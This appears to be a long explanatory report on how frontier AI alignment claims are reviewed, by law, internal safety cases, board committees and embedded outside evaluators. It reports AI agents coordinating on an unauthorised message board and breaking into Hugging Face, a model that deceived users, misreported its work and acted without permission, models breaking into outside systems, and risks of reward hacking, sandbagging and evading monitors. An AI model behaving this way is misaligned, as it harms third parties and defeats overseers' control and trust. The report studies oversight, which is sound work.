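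| Remedy | Licence requirement for foreign users | Block on release | Suspension of release or use |
| Company's safeguard | Negotiation or a lawsuit afterwards | Challenge in federal court | Government must convince the judge first |

When the evidence is uncertain, it matters whether the government can block a model before going to court. Under the Senate draft it could, and the company would then have to go to court, so the model might stay off the market during the dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until Commerce had convinced a judge. Anthropic has an interest in the second arrangement, but its experience in June gives it a fair argument, because a judge would have asked Commerce to explain why a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws justified a recall.

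Anthropic's threshold uses the same figures as California's SB 53, which requires companies to plan for risks of that size. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could intervene only if such a risk were also foreseeable and imminent, and came from a cyber-attack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The last of these is loss of control, so a judge could in principle suspend a model because it was misaligned.

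The threshold would be very hard to meet with the evidence alignment researchers usually have. For example, an evaluator might find that an agent deceives its operators in 3% of tests and behaves better when it notices it is being tested. That would be a serious finding about a model that runs much of a company's software, but it wouldn't show that 50 people are about to die. Business Today points out that none of the incidents in 2026 caused harm on that scale. A lower threshold would allow more misaligned models to be recalled, but it would also make it easier to recall models over weak evidence, as Anthropic says happened with Fable 5.

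Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in the summer. The Senate negotiators mainly disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Government testers would have less reason to please developers than evaluators the developers pay, but CAISI would need many more staff if every release had to wait for its results.

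Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state laws. Technology groups argue that different rules in each state are too burdensome, while most Democrats resist weakening the protections that California, Illinois and New York have adopted. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law, and it presumably considers its own draft strong enough. That draft would replace state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois might never carry out its first mandatory audit, and evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would do that work instead.

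## What responsibility do developers' own safety teams take?

The commenter who answered MiguelDev in 2023 was sure that the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would feel responsible for examining a real alignment plan. Those teams are the best placed to test one. They can train a frontier model twice, with and without the method, and compare the results. Even the European Commission's evaluators might not be able to demand that comparison. The teams can also read the training records and stop a run within minutes. But no law requires them to test any particular method, and they mostly review their own company's work, under policies that the company wrote and can change.

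The main policy is the company's safety framework. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Even under California's SB 53, the developer decides how much evidence of alignment is enough.

### From a training team to a veto

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of an internal review. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in a full safety case.

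*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so an argument that a chatbot is safe would not cover the same model running as an agent with access to a company's servers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

A model may make review harder by interfering with the evidence. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model so capable that its developers could not rule out it deliberately failing tests or undermining monitoring. They could no longer argue that the model was harmless just because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

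Suppose a team at OpenAI has a new training method that it says will stop coding agents from hiding their mistakes. Under the September guidelines, the team would have to explain how it was training, containing and monitoring the agent. It would check the training tasks for "reward hacks", ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. It would also track how often the agent recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which the run would be blocked. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the agent's written reasoning, since the agent might then learn to leave dishonest thoughts out of it.

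Someone from another team would then write a dissent, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. In this example, the dissenter might suspect that the agent had only learned to hide its mistakes from one grader, and ask for tests with a different one.

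The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to pause every run that depends on that case.

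The dissent is probably the most valuable step, because it gives somebody the job of proving the training team wrong. In January 2024, Anthropic announced a team with a similar purpose, to look for ways its own alignment techniques could fail. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's process would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented it. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the power to stop a run is not held at a single level of management. Even then, he doubts the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

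OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and they do not cover what happens to a model after training. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes the reviews a model needs at later stages, one before employees can use it for practical work and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes (isolated computer systems) and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. It depends more on alignment once a model has wider access to people's files and tools. OpenAI therefore relies most on its alignment claim just before it starts selling the model, when a negative verdict would also cost it the most.

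### Who makes the decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, rather than the people who know most about the risks, decides whether to approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, reports that the other two companies also send difficult cases to senior bodies. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Its 2025 policy also called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Like drug law, this puts the burden of proof on the people who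 want to proceed, but the company itself judges whether they have met it.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve a response plan. The framework gives three councils as examples, all inside Google or Google DeepMind. An outsider can't tell from this wording which council would rule on a particular model, or whether one could overrule another.

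In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from non-profit control, calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability.

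The group also complains that the new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. This matters less for alignment than it might seem, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers internal models "in some cases" when the risk is that they will get around human oversight. But OpenAI has a lot of room to decide which cases those are.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

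The Safety and Security Committee has more formal independence than anyone else in OpenAI's process. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the for-profit company that trains the models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The committee reviews the company's safety practices and can require changes, including halting a model's release.

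The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had in practice delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the public does not know which models he meant or what was wrong with them.

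It is less clear that the committee can examine a difficult alignment claim in depth. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the committee had its own staff. Kolter was then the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had promised to have at least one more by late October. A committee like this can ask good questions about a safety case, but it would need technical staff to check the answers without relying on the people who wrote the case.

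Paul Christiano, a member of the committee, could certainly follow the technical argument. He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the use of human feedback to train chatbots, and he was later head of safety at CAISI. In lectures he published with Wiblin, he argued that none of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie is reliable yet. He was speaking only for himself, but the view is striking from someone who helps oversee OpenAI's safety decisions. If he is right, the committee cannot wait for a proven alignment method unless it is prepared to block nearly every model. It would have to judge whether a partial fix, combined with monitoring and other safeguards, is good enough.

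### When OpenAI stopped and when it didn't

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents had been using an unauthorised message board inside the company since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed within a week. The monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

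The people involved had the expertise, the access and the power to stop the tests, and they misjudged the danger. No public record shows whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier problems.

OpenAI was much more willing to stop afterwards. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run to gather "more evidence of alignment", and restarted it on 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff now have 30 minutes to show that a serious security alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An outside regulator is unlikely to act that quickly. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of using the models it covers.

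The clearest case of an alignment test changing a release came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later products.

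This was a real internal review, and it had an effect. It was also a fairly easy case, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Altman told CNBC the decision was part of the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also had something else to sell. The next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. A harder test would be a model that customers were eager to buy and that behaved well in almost every experiment, but showed a few signs that it was only pretending to be aligned.

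### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. He did so in an exchange with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, but that it has much more influence if its models are among the most advanced. A company that stopped alone would lose that influence, and less careful competitors might carry on.

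He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a release without a binding promise. But that delay was over concerns that people would misuse the models, and a promise to pause matters most when a company would rather not keep it. Under the new policy, the same evidence of misalignment could lead to a pause when Anthropic is far ahead and to a release when a competitor is close behind. A safety team could do equally good work in both cases and have much less effect in the second.

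### Three fired researchers

Internal reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the company safely. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give very different reasons for the firings.

OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that three safety researchers it had fired handled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The alleged violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not specify the information involved.

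Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

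Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that everyone still at OpenAI would take the firings to mean they could be next if they raised concerns.

On 8 October, the three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it, and to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models.

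Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule about them. But without the details, nobody outside the company can tell whether these three did. That uncertainty may make their former colleagues more cautious. Somebody asked to write a dissent against an important training run now has to consider whether talking to an outside expert could get them fired.

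### Testing a competitor's models

A developer's safety team can also check a competitor's alignment claims, which it has little reason to judge leniently. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes.

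The exercise let each company see behaviour that its own tests might have missed. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release, and neither company could see how the other had trained them. It is unclear whether they have repeated it. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for AI safety standards by early 2027, so cooperation may take another form.

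### Would they read an outsider's proposal?

OpenAI gives outsiders a few ways to contribute to its safety work, but none of them commits it to reviewing an outsider's method. When it published its guidelines for safety cases, it invited "feedback from the community" but didn't commit to replying. According to The Next Web (2026), it launched a Safety Fellowship in April that invites external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. Someone like MiguelDev might be able to develop his shutdown method there, but he would first have to be accepted. OpenAI also pays outside organisations to test its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI invites these testers and approves what they publish.

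Any channel at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be just as voluntary. A sympathetic employee probably couldn't do much alone. An OpenAI researcher might read MiguelDev's file and try the method on a small model in an afternoon. To use it in a frontier run, the researcher would have to persuade a training team to defend it in a safety case, answer the dissent and take responsibility for the result. These requirements are sensible, but they make it easier to stay with methods the team already knows.

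### Expertise and money

The main argument for leaving review to developers' own teams is that nobody else can do it as well. In the coding agent example, an outside tester could show that the agent still hides some mistakes. OpenAI's staff could also check earlier versions to find when this began, change the training and see whether the behaviour stopped.

The main argument against internal review is that the company controls everything the reviewers need. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said his alignment team had been "struggling for compute", although the company had promised it 20% of its computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team. It disbanded the successor team in February 2026 and later moved its safety work into its research organisation. The move could help safety staff influence training earlier,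 but it could also leave them reporting to the people whose work they check.

Current and former OpenAI employees wrote in 2024 that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They did not believe special corporate structures were enough to change this. Those incentives are probably stronger now, since Anthropic has filed to go public and OpenAI reportedly plans to do the same.

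People with expertise in AI may also lack expertise in safety. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches before resigning in autumn 2026. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, agreed that the company had not adopted enough from professional safety engineering. Robinson thinks adopting more safety engineering practices would still not be enough for alignment, which he calls a science problem because nobody yet knows how to solve it.

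Many people inside these companies seem to take the problem seriously. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have asked whether their most advanced internal models can be released safely at all. The commenter's guess that they feel personally responsible was probably right for many of them, but they can act on that feeling only as far as their employer allows.

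On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary written with AI assistance, described OpenAI's proposal that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they go beyond agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not proposed a threshold or said how a developer would pass.

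## What authority do outside evaluators have inside the companies?

A developer's safety team can test an alignment claim better than anyone else, but it works for the company that makes the claim. Outside evaluators don't work for the company, and some developers have given them much more access since 2025. By late 2026, six researchers from the non-profit METR had desks and company laptops at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from the inside. None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Each company decides what they can see, and they influence it mainly through what they tell its staff and what they publish.

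### From finished models to training records

Outside review used to mean testing a model shortly before its release. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, and the teams used their own methods to test how long it could work alone and whether it would scheme or deceive people. Such tests can catch misbehaviour, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test.

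Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It argues that tests of the final model will not be enough to assess this risk, and wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments". The assessors would examine checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training), the tasks the model practised on, the scores it earned and the developer's response to any warning signs.

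Suppose an early checkpoint of a coding agent lied about its failed tests, and the developer then penalised every lie that a grader caught. The finished agent might have become honest, or it might now lie only where graders can't catch it, and it could pass the same final test either way. An assessor who read the training records would at least learn that the problem had existed and how the developer had dealt with it.

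Pre-release tests also gave evaluators little influence over the release. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments. Anthropic released the model that month anyway.

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, because a company's staff may already be using them. Its work then moved inside the companies in stages. In October 2025 it reviewed an unredacted draft of a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). By March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

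### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

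OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total after two more visits, according to Mother Jones. Their main difficulty was now finding time to go through the records rather than getting them. They had far too little time to do all the reading themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

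OpenAI was also testing a more planned arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several flaws. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

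OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed something important.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. The evaluators' staff would work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, also calls for outside assessment.

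### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Reuters reported that the two companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic then became more open in the talks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a three-tier system.

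Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, also gets access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

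OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. Besides Apollo and METR, the company chose Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
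| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | In September, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's"; in October, it was still more limited | More limited than METR's so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
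| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, approved researchers | No results about internal-only models |
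| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The companies differ most in how evaluators can talk to employees. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

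Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning about an agent switching off its monitor, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This rule keeps rumours out of public reports, but asking for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what its employees have been talking about. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

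The redaction terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI are fairly similar. Anthropic can remove only information in categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Both arrangements are better than the one in OpenAI's summer pilot, where evaluators couldn't disclose redactions at all.

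The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator may work for several competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

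Less is public about how evaluators are paid than about what access they get. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to risk offending a developer. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to seem trustworthy. The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too.

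Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an independent reviewer. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping engineers debug a training run is different from judging whether their alignment claim is true.

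### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but wrote that the agreements clearly did not meet Altman's pledge. The agreements are for short pilots with limited access to staff, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn made a similar complaint. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why they were still having these conversations after Altman's public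 commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks interviews with staff matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI's own documents support much of the magazine's criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

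OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

For some alignment claims she has a point. Apollo will examine four of them:

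- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence about the first two should mostly be in checkpoints, training data and test results, which Apollo can ask for, so reading every Slack message would add little. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and can design new experiments when its first searches find nothing.

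One warning sign before the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI staff had advised in June against stopping a suspicious evaluation. An evaluator studying checkpoints would probably never have learned this, but one who could read staff messages or talk freely to a worried engineer might have. Apollo's third claim, about what models have done inside the company, also depends on whether employees noticed and recorded incidents. OpenAI called these agreements a first phase, so it may still keep Altman's promise, but it had not done so by early December.

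### What METR's reviews changed

METR has examined developers more often than any other embedded evaluator, so its reviews are the best evidence of what happens after an outsider reaches a verdict.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

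The companies had no duty to respond to this warning. The attack on Hugging Face came about two months later. In that attack, hundreds of agents coordinated without permission from OpenAI, their developer, though it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

The companies couldn't veto the May report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information. METR admitted that it needs good relationships with developers and that this affected its judgment. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but a company could still influence the report without a veto because METR wanted to be invited back.

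METR has had more visible influence on Anthropic's written arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little danger of catastrophically speeding up AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as the updated review anticipated. However, it is easier to get a company to correct a document than to change or withdraw a model it is already selling.

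Anthropic's next risk report came in August, and METR reviewed two sections of it. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is closer to an alignment claim, but METR reviewed it less thoroughly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's agreement with Anthropic predated the new access terms, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

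METR's reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they could not search training records for evidence that Anthropic had missed or left out. A favourable review with these limits is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research, which concerns AI systems that speed up the development of more powerful ones. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

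After reading a report by her METR colleagues on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

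METR's opinion did not bind Anthropic, because the disagreement was about Anthropic's own policy and Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed a threshold it wrote. The review also appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed, so even a binding verdict would have come too late to affect what Anthropic's staff did with those models in July.

Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could say that evidence was missing, but critics couldn't check whether METR had read that evidence correctly.

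One of METR's clearest effects on Anthropic came outside a review, when Anthropic found its own mistake while preparing records for METR. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff gathering material to share with METR noticed transcripts that the scan had missed, and found a fourth break-in among them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

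### Minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September setting out what embedded evaluators should be able to expect. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR and Transluce. They ask for five things:

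1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control their own reports and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company brings in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company can't retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
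5. They have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Neither company clearly meets all five conditions. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth. The letter makes an exception only for data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details if an assessment really needs them. OpenAI does better on the second condition because it has four evaluators at the highest level, compared with Anthropic's one, but OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact conflict with the fifth.

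Under the first condition, evaluators also should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture would fail this condition if it did much other work with Anthropic, even if all its evaluators were honest. The condition is hard to meet because firms with enough staff to examine several developers at once often sell AI services.

The fourth condition, a guarantee of several years' funding, would be especially useful to a small organisation. Suppose an evaluator gets half its income from one developer and finds that the developer's new alignment method doesn't work. It can publish the finding and risk losing the contract, or describe the result more gently and keep its staff. Guaranteed funding would make it much easier to publish the finding.

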